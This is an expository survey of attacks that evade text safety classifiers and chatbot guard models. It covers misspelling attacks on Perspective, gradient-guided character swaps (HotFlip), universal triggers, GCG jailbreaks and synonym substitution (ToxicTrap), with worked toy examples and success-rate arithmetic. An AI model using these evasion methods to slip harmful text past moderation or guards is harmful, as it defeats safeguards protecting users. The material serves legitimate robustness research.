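# Optimization attacks on text safety classifiers, and what they imply for a learned concept of coercive threats

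## Text safety classifiers and what counts as defeating one

A text safety classifier is a trained model that estimates whether a piece of writing belongs to a category of harm, such as insults, threats of violence or instructions for making a weapon. Newspapers use these models to hold back abusive comments, games and social platforms use them to check messages between users, and AI companies use them to screen both the questions people ask chatbots and the answers. People have looked for ways around them from the start. Google launched its Perspective API, an online service that scores comments for toxicity, in 2017, and *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) showed that misspelling an insult could lower its score.

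### From text to score to label

Most safety classifiers produce a number first and a verdict second. The arithmetic is easy to follow in Shieldstral, a recent model from the French company Mistral AI. An operator writes a yes/no question, for instance whether a text promotes violence, and the model takes the question and the text together. It then computes one raw number for the answer "yes" and another for "no". Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, convert the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

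$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The threshold is 0.5. Suppose a rude comment produces 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". The score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82, so the classifier flags the comment. If the writer swaps one word and the "yes" number drops to 0.4, the score falls to about 0.48 and the classifier no longer flags it. With a threshold of 0.9, it would not have flagged the original comment either.

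Operators choose different thresholds. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of how often language models produce toxic text, counted anything above 0.5 on Perspective as toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) used 0.75. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for publishers' comment sections, rejects anything above 0.8 by default. A comment that scores 0.77 is toxic in both studies but acceptable under the plugin's default. An attacker whose text starts at 0.84 has to lower the score by 0.04 to pass the plugin's threshold and by 0.34 to pass the one in *RealToxicityPrompts*, so a claim to have evaded a classifier means little without the threshold.

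A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also raises the false positive rate, the share of acceptable texts that the classifier flags. Every threshold in the previous paragraph would have flagged the comment "holy shit, you are perfect!", which Perspective scored at 0.83 and every human rater in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found harmless.

Researchers disagree about what the score means. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) adopts a common reading, that a score of 0.7 means seven readers in ten would find the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject this reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. They cite technical documentation according to which the developers normalised the scores against a test set that was half toxic and half not, a mix that no real comment section resembles.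 In such a set, a score of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 7 to 3 that a comment is toxic. If only one comment in twenty is toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 7 to 57, or about 11%. That rough calculation fits the results from human raters in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, where toxic comments became more common as the score rose but did not outnumber harmless ones at any score level. So an attack that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.4 has changed the model's output, but the drop doesn't show that people would judge the text differently.

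### Comment scorers, platform models and guard models

Perspective is the standard example of a comment scorer. Its maker, the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, defines toxicity in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. Besides a toxicity score, Perspective returns scores for attributes such as insult and threat. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It scores each text in isolation, with no information about who is speaking to whom, and Hartmann and colleagues report that it ignores everything after the first 501 characters.

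Much of the older attack research targeted Perspective, which is still in service in early December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will stay active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will offer no migration support. Jigsaw had already retrained the model without notice. When researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* texts with a later version, about 10,000 of them moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but rerunning the attacks requires using Perspective to score newly altered sentences, which nobody outside Google will be able to do after this month.

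Platform moderation models sort text into a fixed list of categories based on a company's rules. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a free service that scores text in each of thirteen categories and gives an overall "flagged" verdict. One category is threatening harassment, which requires violence or serious harm. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes the game platform Roblox's list of 25 categories, which range from terrorism to scams and attempts to lure users off the platform.

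A guard model screens the inputs or outputs of another model, usually a chatbot, and is often a language model itself. One current example is Mistral AI's Shieldstral, whose weights anyone can download. The *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) page dates its public preview to August 4, 2026. On text benchmarks it reaches an average F1 of 84.9%, level with an OpenAI guard several times its size. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that are flagged.) Guards of this generation still miss many harmful texts on fixed test sets, before anyone tries to exploit a particular guard. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, the best guard caught 84% of unsafe texts, and some of the larger ones missed up to 75%.

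Part of the reason is how people build classifiers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of a traditional classifier collect thousands of examples and label them under a written policy, but don't train the model on the policy itself. The model learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of labeled examples. Newer guard models, including Shieldstral, take the policy or question as part of their input, which makes them easier to adapt to a new policy or question, but they can still learn shortcuts.

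Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, measured one such shortcut in a guard they had trained to score chatbot answers. Of the 144,721 unsafe answers in its training data, 141,599 were harmful from the first word, so a model could do well in training by scoring the user's question and ignoring the answer. When tested on matched pairs, one safe and one unsafe answer to the same question, the guard handled 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Training it again on 106,043 counterexamples and averaging the result with the original model raised mean F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6. The original model was largely a classifier of questions, though its F1 of 72.8 made it look like a mediocre classifier of answers. An attacker searching for errors will tend to find the inputs where the shortcut gives a different result from the policy.

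### When an altered text counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model misclassifies it. The idea comes from research on classifiers in general and is most familiar from images, where the change can be a faint shift in many pixels that leaves the photograph looking the same to a person. In text, only invisible characters and lookalike letters from other alphabets work this way. A reader can see any edit to the visible wording, and changing even a single letter may change what the sentence says.

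An attack on a text classifier is valid only if a human reader would still give the altered text its original label. For example, someone might rewrite the comment "Only an idiot would vote for that" as "Only a person with nothing between the ears would vote for that." The comment is still an insult, so the classifier is wrong if it now passes it. Someone might instead write "Only an optimist would vote for that." The score will probably drop here too, but it should, because the insult is gone. If the classifier passes both versions, an automatic count of label changes would record two successful attacks, though only the first is valid.

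Real classifiers fail in the way the rewrite illustrates, sometimes on much smaller edits. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that when a swear word was inserted into the middle of "nobody", Perspective scored the result at 0.93 with spaces around the swear word and 0.21 without them, though English readers would take both versions as the same remark.

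In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), volunteers relabelled 200 altered texts from each of two datasets, all of which had fooled the target model. Their labels matched the originals for 77% of the texts in one dataset and 84% in the other, so 23% and 16% of the apparent successes seem to have failed the human test. Some of these mismatches may be ordinary disagreement, since volunteers do not always agree with the official labels on unaltered text either. Neither dataset concerned safety. Still, discounting 23% of the successes would lower a reported success rate of 90% to about 70%.

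The wording of the human check also matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) objects to asking people whether two sentences are "similar", because sentences with opposite meanings can differ by a single word. It proposes that judges rate from 1 to 5 whether the meaning is preserved, and that an attack count only if its average rating reaches a set minimum. Some studies also require good grammar, or text that would not make a reader suspicious. Others accept a harmful sentence with gibberish attached, because the harmful part is still legible. That seems right for safety purposes, since an abusive message does not become acceptable because it looks odd.

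### Evading the classifier and persuading the chatbot

To post harmful text on a comment page, an attacker only has to get it past the classifier with its meaning intact. When the target is a chatbot, a forbidden request has to pass any guard on the input, the chatbot has to comply, and its answer has to pass any guard on the output.

These are separate achievements, and one can make another harder. A request disguised heavily enough to get past the input guard may be too garbled for the chatbot to interpret. A persuasive story may get the chatbot to answer, but the output guard may still cut the answer off. Lenin and colleagues built their guard to check output. It scores each word fragment of an answer as the chatbot produces it, and signals harm when one fragment reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. The application can then stop the answer. When their testers get through, they record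 which layer should have stopped the attempt.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a guarded model to give help it should refuse. Jailbreak and evasion results often appear side by side in the literature, so it helps to check which layer failed in each case. A chatbot that complies after coaxing is evidence about the chatbot's own training, and about a classifier only if one was screening the conversation.

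### What the attacker sees

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker access. With the most access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the output would change if any part of the input changed slightly. At the next level, the attacker can submit texts and read the scores. With the least access, the attacker sees only the final output, which for a classifier is whether the text was flagged.

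In practice, these levels of access differ in how much an attacker learns from each attempt. Suppose an edit lowers a score from 0.82 to 0.71 and the threshold is 0.5. An attacker who can read scores learns that the edit helped and builds on it. One who sees only the verdict gets "flagged" both times and learns almost nothing. One with gradients may be able to guess whether the edit would lower the score without trying it.

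All three situations occur in practice. Anyone can download Shieldstral's weights. Developers who call OpenAI's moderation service get scores. A person typing into a comment box, or into a chatbot with a hidden guard, usually learns only that the text was rejected. But an attacker who can't see the target's weights or scores can still develop an attack on a similar downloadable model and try it on the target. When an attack also works on a model it wasn't built against, this is called transfer, and it isn't guaranteed.

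A universal attack is one that works on many inputs or requests, for example a fixed string of words that lowers the score of most texts it is added to. The search for one may take a lot of resources, but the attacker only has to run it once. Studies differ on how many inputs an attack must work on to count as universal.

An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. Static testing replays a fixed list of old attacks, and can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues examined twelve defences for language models, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, rearrange or mark up the model's prompt to stop prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model will process. Static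 attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attackers had large computing budgets by design, so the results show that the defences can fail, but not how little computing an attacker would need. Neither Spotlighting nor Prompt Sandwiching is a classifier, but static tests can also make a classifier look more robust than it is.

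### Success rates and the number of tries

An attack success rate is the share of attempts or targets on which an attack works. These two measures can differ greatly, because an attack may make many attempts on one target. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* counts a success whenever the attack can find a working alteration of a given input, however many queries that takes. Nasr and colleagues count 500 steps of 512 queries each for a well-known gradient-guided method, which comes to 256,000 queries for a single short string. Another study might allow only one query and also report its result as an attack success rate.

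If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Even if *p* is only 5%, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is about 92%.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |

Independence is a strong assumption, and repeated attempts can succeed less or more often than the table shows. If the 5% is an average over many requests because one in twenty always works and the rest never do, repeating a failed request gains nothing. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the table. Either way, a classifier that is defeated 5% of the time in one try is very different from one that is defeated 5% of the time in a thousand tries.

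An AI agent that negotiates for someone has to distinguish coercive threats (roughly, proposals to leave someone worse off unless they comply) from ordinary offers, and whatever it learned in training to do this is in effect a classifier. The other side may benefit if the agent mistakes a threat for an offer. If the other side is also more capable than the agent and can try many wordings, the agent's accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor guide to how well it will recognize that side's threats.

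## Gradient-guided token search and universal triggers

### Misspelling by hand

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* describes the earliest published attack on Perspective, which required only typing phrases into the public demonstration page. The researchers could see the scores but not the model or its training data. They took nine insulting phrases from Perspective's own website, which scored between 0.79 and 0.91, and misspelled the insults, for instance by doubling a letter or putting a full stop in the middle of a word. The new scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.20. Random misspellings were somewhat less effective, so an attacker might have to try several. But a misspelling that lowered the score of one phrase also lowered the score of others, so an attacker could build up a dictionary of them.

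Perspective also made the opposite mistake. It gave "It's stupid and wrong" a score of 0.89, and "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 0.83. Both errors suggest that the model's scores depended more on particular strings of letters than on meaning.

An obvious remedy is to correct the spelling before scoring the text. Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, tried this on 24 toxic comments from the same website. They generated 1,000 disguised versions of each comment at a moderate level of corruption and another 1,000 at an extreme level. Moderate corruption brought Perspective's average score below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments. They then added a filter that looked for disguised versions of listed words and restored the normal spelling. With the filter, the average returned to within 0.03 of the original score for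 all but three comments, though processing took about twice as long. The test favored the filter, because they had compiled the word list from the same 24 comments, whereas a filter on a real comment page would encounter insults that weren't on its list.

Google was also updating the model. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) scored the nine misspelled phrases again and found that the average had risen from 0.14 to 0.72. They then combined two other simple edits and got all nine phrases below 0.40. In *All You Need is "Leet"*, Kahu and Ahuja (2025) likewise report high scores for the original misspellings, but they cite nothing later than 2019, so the test is probably about that old. They also found edits that did work. With their best combination, 86.8% of a collection of hateful tweets fell out of the band they defined as toxic (above 0.66) or received no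 score. Excluding the unscored tweets, the figure was about 80%.

Retraining and spelling correction dealt with the published edits, but within a year or two other people, still choosing edits by intuition, had found new ones. An attacker who has the model's weights can instead calculate which edits to try.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

A 100-character comment in a 96-symbol alphabet allows 9,500 one-character substitutions. Testing them all takes 9,500 runs of the model, and testing all pairs takes tens of millions. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effect of each one-character substitution from a single run of the model and one gradient computation.

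Their method relies on one-hot encoding, in which a character-level classifier receives each character as a column of numbers with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the actual character is 1 and the rest are 0. The method also uses the loss, *J*, which measures how wrong the model is. For a classifier, *J* is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. *J* is close to 0 when the model is confidently right and grows as *p* shrinks, so the attacker tries to increase it.

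The gradient computation gives the partial derivative of *J* with respect to every entry in every column, including the entries that are currently 0. Swapping character *a* for character *b* at position *i* takes the *a* entry from 1 to 0 and the *b* entry from 0 to 1. If *J* responded to these changes in a straight line, the effect of the swap would be

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

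where $x_i^{(a)}$ is the entry for *a* at position *i*. HotFlip evaluates this difference for every position and every replacement, which takes only subtraction, and picks the largest.

For example, a classifier that decides whether a single word is about the weather might give "rain" a probability of 0.90, so *J* would be 0.105. The derivatives below are invented.

| Swap | Result | Derivative for new letter | Derivative for old letter | Estimated rise in *J* |
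|---|---|---|---|---|
| r → v | vain | 1.4 | −0.6 | 2.0 |
| i → u | raun | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.7 |
| n → m | raim | 0.7 | −0.5 | 1.2 |

The first swap has the highest estimate, but it produces a different English word, so a change of label would be correct. Ebrahimi and colleagues ruled out such swaps. Of the two remaining candidates, "raun" has the higher estimate. Suppose the attacker now runs the classifier on both. It gives "raun" a probability of 0.60, which raises *J* by 0.41, and "raim" a probability of 0.30, which raises *J* by 1.10. Despite its lower estimate, "raim" is a much better attack, and only "raim" changes the label.

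Estimates go wrong in this way because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change. Replacing an "i" with a "u" is a full step, and the slope may change considerably along the way. The practical solution is to use the gradient to shortlist swaps, then run the model on the resulting texts. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches on their own toxicity classifier. With a standard search based on estimates, they needed an average of 4.5 swaps to change the classification of a toxic comment. When they checked more candidates by running the model, they needed 3.2, but the attack took almost three times as long.

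One swap is often not enough, so HotFlip uses beam search to find a series of swaps. The attacker keeps several partly altered versions of the text, say ten, computes fresh derivatives for each, tries the most promising next swaps, and keeps the best ten results. The derivatives have to be fresh because each swap changes the effect of the next. Keeping ten versions gives the attacker alternatives if a promising first swap doesn't lead to a successful attack.

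Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics. They let the attack change up to 10% of a story's characters. It made the classifier at least 90% confident in a wrong topic on more than 90% of the stories. When any wrong topic counted as a success, regardless of confidence, the attack changed 4.2% of the characters on average. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy at naming the topic was 87.5% on the original stories and 85.7% on the altered ones.

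HotFlip was less effective at replacing whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted it to a word-level classifier of film reviews, allowing only replacements that were close in meaning and had the same part of speech. With one or two replacements, they could fool the classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. Gradients are good at finding damaging character changes, but most of the words they suggest would change the sentence's meaning. Methods built around synonym substitution came later.

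### Attacking Perspective through a stand-in

Gil and colleagues adapted HotFlip to attack a classifier whose weights they did not have. They trained their own toxicity classifier on Wikipedia comments that Google's parent company had published, ran HotFlip against it, and recorded each swap. They then trained a second network to predict which character HotFlip would change in a comment and what the replacement would be. This network needed no gradients and produced attacks of similar quality 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip.

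To test the attack on Perspective, the researchers had the imitator alter each of 136 toxic comments until their own classifier put its probability of toxicity below 0.5. This took an average of five swaps per comment. The mean Perspective score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost the "toxic" label, which the study applied to scores above 0.7.

The search didn't use Perspective's scores, so the 42% is a success rate for a single try at each comment. An attacker who could read the scores and keep trying would probably have succeeded more often. But the criterion for success was also fairly lenient. A comment that went from 0.75 to 0.69 counted, though an operator with a threshold of 0.5 would still have caught it.

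Gil and colleagues also asked five annotators whether the comments were toxic, and the annotators said yes for 87.6% of the attacked comments and 89.8% of the originals. These attacked comments came from a slightly different version of the imitator and were not the 136 sent to Perspective, so the result can't confirm that all of the 42% were valid attacks. But it does suggest that few of them are likely to have lost their meaning.

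### One trigger for many inputs

HotFlip starts again with every new text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked instead for a few words that would mislead a model when placed in front of any text at all. They kept most of HotFlip's machinery and changed the objective:

$$\text{choose } t \text{ to minimise} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(f(t, x_k),\, c\big)$$

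Here *t* is the trigger, *x*<sub>k</sub> is the *k*-th of *N* texts in a collection, *f*(*t*, *x*<sub>k</sub>) is the model's output when the trigger comes before that text, *c* is the label the attacker wants, and ℒ is the loss measured against that label. This time the attacker tries to make the loss small, averaged over the *N* texts. A good trigger therefore works well on average, even if it isn't the best choice for any particular text.

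The search begins with a placeholder such as "the the the". Word-level models represent each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the estimated effect of putting word *w* in the trigger's *i*-th place is

$$\left(\mathbf{e}_w - \mathbf{e}_i\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} \mathcal{L}$$

where **e**<sub>w</sub> and **e**<sub>i</sub> are the embeddings of the new word and the current one, and the gradient is an average over a batch of texts. This is HotFlip's difference between new and old, written for embeddings. Suppose that one candidate word would change the loss on three reviews by −0.9, +0.3 and −0.6, and another would change it by −0.5 on each. The averages are −0.4 and −0.5, so the search prefers the second word. It goes through the places in the trigger one after another, moves on to a new batch of texts, and repeats until the trigger stops improving.

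Wallace and colleagues first attacked a model that labelled film reviews positive or negative. They excluded opinion words from the search, since putting "terrible" in front of a positive review might legitimately change its label. The search returned three words with no apparent connection to each other or to the review. Adding them to the front of positive reviews reduced the model's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger reduced it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. A different three-word trigger reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

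The second target was natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Wallace and colleagues added one word to the start of the second sentence. They searched for the word using the gradients of two models and kept a third model out of the search to test whether the attack transferred. The table shows each model's accuracy on pairs where the first sentence implies the second.

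| Word in front of the second sentence | First model in the search | Second model in the search | Model kept aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| "nobody" | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| "championship" | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |

With "nobody" in front, the second model labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. "Nobody" is a negative word and could change how a person reads the sentence too, but "championship" is not negative and causes almost as many errors.

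The last column shows nearly perfect transfer. Conditions favoured it, since all three models were trained on the same dataset and the third shared its basic design with one of the other two. Transfer was weaker in a reading comprehension task, where Wallace and colleagues built a trigger to make a model answer any "who" question with one fixed name. It succeeded on 48.3% of questions for the model they built it against, but on only 21.9%, 15.4% and 4.2% for three others. A trigger that has to work on several models is less likely to depend on the quirks of one, and when they used two separately trained copies of the first model in the search, the success rates on the other three rose to 28.9%, 33.5% and 7.3%.

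Once someone has published a universal trigger, people with no expertise and no access to gradients can use it by copying and pasting.

### Why triggers exist

It may seem strange that one irrelevant word could overturn a model's judgement on almost every input. For the inference task, Wallace and colleagues found most of the explanation in the training data. They measured how strongly each word went together with each label, using a standard quantity called pointwise mutual information:

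$$\text{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

The value is 0 if word *w* and label *y* occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Suppose a word appears in 300 of the second sentences, 240 of those pairs are contradictions, and a third of all pairs are contradictions. The word then occurs with that label 2.4 times as often as chance would predict. During training, a model can reduce its errors by treating the word as evidence of a contradiction without using the first sentence. This shortcut also improves accuracy on ordinary test data from the same source, so measuring accuracy there doesn't reveal the problem.

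In the real dataset, "nobody" had the strongest association with contradiction of any word, and the other triggers also ranked high. Wallace and colleagues then skipped the gradient search and took words from the top of this ranking, which anyone with a copy of the dataset could produce by counting words. Putting "no" in front of the second sentence reduced one model's accuracy on implied pairs to 2.26%, and "tv" reduced it to 1.45%.

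The explanation also fits the cases where triggers had less effect. On contradictory pairs, they lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models recognised implication partly by how many words the two sentences had in common. A fixed word can't increase the overlap in every pair, so a universal trigger can't exploit this cue, though an attacker who could edit each pair separately might be able to.

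Dataset bias explains less of the triggers' success in reading comprehension, where triggers made from strongly associated words did only slightly better than inserting the target answer by itself. The models seemed to rely on a cruder rule of picking something of the right type near words that usually surround an answer. When Wallace and colleagues cut the questions down to the single word "who", "when" or "where", the triggers worked every time. The triggers still expose a habit the models picked up in training, but word counts alone would not have revealed it.

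Safety classifiers also learn from labelled examples and acquire similar tendencies. For example, Lenin and colleagues found that a guard model was scoring questions instead of answers.

Hate-speech classifiers have a more general weakness that can be exploited without gradients. Gröndahl and colleagues added 10 to 50 randomly chosen common English words to the end of hateful posts. This lowered one classifier's F1 score for hate speech from 0.70 to 0.27, or to 0.15 when the words came from harmless posts in the training data. A second classifier's score fell from 0.69 to 0.18 with common words and to 0.14 with words from the harmless posts. Spammers had used the same trick years earlier, padding messages with words that filters associated with legitimate mail.

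Gröndahl and colleagues argue that this happens because classifiers measure how much of a text is hateful, when they should detect whether it contains any hate at all. A crude classifier might give each word a score and flag posts whose average is above 0.5. A hateful post of ten words with an average of 0.8 would be flagged. After someone adds 30 bland words that score 0.1 each, the average is (10 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.1) / 40, or about 0.28, and the post passes, though it contains as much abuse as before. The two classes are asymmetrical because an insult makes a message insulting however many friendly words surround it, and ordinary training doesn't teach a classifier this.

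The padding barely affected one of the seven classifiers in the study, whose F1 score fell from 0.50 to 0.48 with common words. Most of the non-hateful examples in its training data were offensive posts full of swearing, so bland words did not indicate the non-hateful class. This is further evidence that the weakness comes from the data. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest going back to keyword lists, which padding cannot dilute, though a list of swear words would also flag much harmless swearing. They also tried adversarial training, and adding padded posts to the training data restored much of the lost performance.

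### From classifiers to chatbots

In 2019 Wallace and colleagues used their trigger search to make GPT-2, an early language model, produce racist text. Chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests were harder to attack, and some researchers reported that they could not find reliable attacks by automatic search. Zou, Wang and colleagues succeeded in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), using a method they named Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

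GCG works like HotFlip, but with a different goal and more checking. Because a chatbot has no "toxic" label to flip, the search tries to raise the probability that the chatbot begins by agreeing to a request it would normally refuse. As in the "rain" example, the gradient supplies a shortlist of replacements, and the search runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, worked in much the same way, but it considered one position in the trigger at a time, whereas GCG draws its candidates from all positions. In a test that required making a chatbot produce an exact string of text, this small change raised the success rate from AutoPrompt's 25% to GCG's 88%.

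Zou and colleagues also borrowed the idea of averaging, looking for a single string that worked across many requests and several openly available chatbots. They then tried it on commercial chatbots, where it worked up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack may have carried over so well to OpenAI's models because the openly available chatbots had been trained partly on ChatGPT's answers. All of these results are jailbreaks, so they are weak evidence about safety classifiers. Researchers have also found universal triggers for guard models. In *TROPT* (2026), for example, Ben-Tov and Sharif did so for a popular prompt injection detector.

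### Limits of gradient search

Gradient search usually produces odd-looking text, because it picks whatever lowers the loss and nothing in the objective rewards grammar or sense. Odd text may be good enough for someone who only needs to get an abusive comment past a filter. But a moderator who sees it will be suspicious, and a program can flag passages to which a language model assigns very low probability. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, tried to produce more natural triggers by restricting the search to common grammatical patterns and penalising improbable word sequences. Their triggers cut a sentiment model's accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to as little as 4%. However, unlike Wallace and colleagues, they did not exclude words that express an opinion, and the triggers they print are plainly insults. With one of these at the top, even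 a glowing review might reasonably leave a reader unsure of the reviewer's opinion. Writing "bad" three times was enough to cut the same model's accuracy to 38%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether triggers can be both natural and innocuous.

Gradient search also takes a lot of computing, at least against language models. GCG needs 256,000 queries to find one short string, and a commercial service would probably notice that many. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on four open chatbots, giving each the same amount of computing, roughly that of one original GCG run. HotFlip came last by a clear margin, and two refinements of GCG came first. A method that replaced the gradient with random numbers did about as well as GCG. The same method with a real gradient ranked significantly higher, so gradients do help, but much of GCG's strength seems to come from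 trying many candidates and keeping the best.

That matters for attackers who don't have the weights but can read the model's scores, because they can still use the simpler half. An attacker who sees only verdicts may have to rely on transfer from a stand-in model. With one attack, Zou and colleagues had success rates from 2.1% to 84% on models outside the search. An attacker has no good way to tell which end of that range to expect before trying the attack on the real target.

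In 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged that gradient-based attacks on language models were "still unreliable". Small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways, so the gradient at the current text is a poor guide, and the methods need a lot of tuning. They recommended searching in ordinary text instead. In their own tests, however, a gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against a defence that adds a specially optimised prompt to block harmful answers. The methods have since improved. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had AI agents redesign the search algorithms. The best result got up to 80% of a set of harmful queries past an open guard model, while existing methods got less than 50% past it.

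## Rewording that keeps the meaning

People can try to get an abusive comment past a filter by rewording it, which is simpler than gradient search. Reworded text reads normally, so a program that flags improbable strings is unlikely to catch it, and a spelling corrector has nothing to correct. But the new wording may be milder or make a slightly different claim, which rarely happens with a misspelling, so someone has to judge whether the message is still the same.

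The examples in this table all start from "Only an idiot would vote for that."

| Kind of rewording | Example | What should survive | Usual judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | "Only a fool would vote for that." | The meaning of each word | Similarity software, sometimes paid readers |
| Paraphrase or change of style | "You'd have to be pretty dim to vote for that." | The meaning of the whole sentence | A language model |
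| Indirect expression | "People who vote for that shouldn't be left alone with scissors." | What a reader would conclude | A reader who knows the context, or a model that grades a chatbot's answer |

The more freely someone rewords a text, the harder it is to check automatically that the meaning has stayed the same. A program can use a thesaurus to match "idiot" with "fool", but a thesaurus won't help it check a rewording that connects voting with scissors.

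### ToxicTrap: replacing one word at a time

In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) describe ToxicTrap, an attack they first presented in 2023. It needs the classifier's scores but not its weights, and it works much like many other synonym attacks.

ToxicTrap first ranks the words in a toxic text by how much the score changes when a meaningless placeholder replaces each one. Starting with the top-ranked word, it then looks up 20 possible substitutes, the word's nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings adjusted to put synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. It discards any substitute that is a different part of speech or that changes the sentence too much, and keeps the most effective of the rest. If the classifier still flags the text, ToxicTrap moves on to the next word. This kind of search is called greedy because it never goes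 back to a word it has settled.

Suppose a classifier gives "What a clueless referee" a toxicity score of 0.90. Blanking out "clueless" lowers the score to 0.30, and blanking out any other word barely changes it, so the attack starts by replacing "clueless". The score is 0.81 with "ignorant", 0.62 with "uninformed", and 0.41 with "hapless". If the threshold is 0.5, the attack succeeds with "hapless", after about seven queries.

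ToxicTrap measures how much a sentence has changed by using a sentence encoder to turn the original and the reworded version into lists of numbers, then comparing the lists. Their similarity must be at least 0.84, where 1 means identical. ToxicTrap also limits the share of words changed to 10%, but successful attacks on tweets changed about 19% on average, perhaps because a single word is often more than a tenth of a tweet.

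The best-known result is ToxicTrap's attack on a multilabel classifier, which gave each comment one score for being benign and five for kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats. An attack succeeded if it brought all five toxicity scores below 0.5 and the benign score above 0.5. ToxicTrap did this for 98.75% of the comments that the classifier had correctly flagged, using an average of 49 queries per comment. That version could both substitute synonyms and alter individual characters, for instance by swapping in lookalike letters. With synonyms alone, the success rate was 95.9%. Against a classifier of offensive tweets, the success rate was 72.2% with both kinds of change and 66.7% with synonyms alone. Retraining that classifier on the attack's output made it much harder to fool.

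Attacks also succeeded more often when they had more substitutes to choose from. Against the multilabel classifier, synonym substitution alone succeeded 84.3% of the time with 5 candidates per word, 95.9% with 20 and 97.9% with 50. But a word's fiftieth-nearest neighbour is less likely to be a real synonym than its fifth.

### How many of the substitutes are synonyms

All these success rates count any altered text that passed the automatic checks, but a human reviewer would reject some of the examples that Bespalov and colleagues print. In a tweet complaining about a band's "shitty arena tour", the attack changes the phrase to "lousy arena tour". The opinion is the same, but many readers would find only the original offensive, and if so the classifier was right to change its label. In another tweet, the attack replaces a slur for gay men with "fatigue", a synonym for an unrelated sense of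 the word. Other versions of the attack replaced that slur with a different slur, which is a valid evasion.

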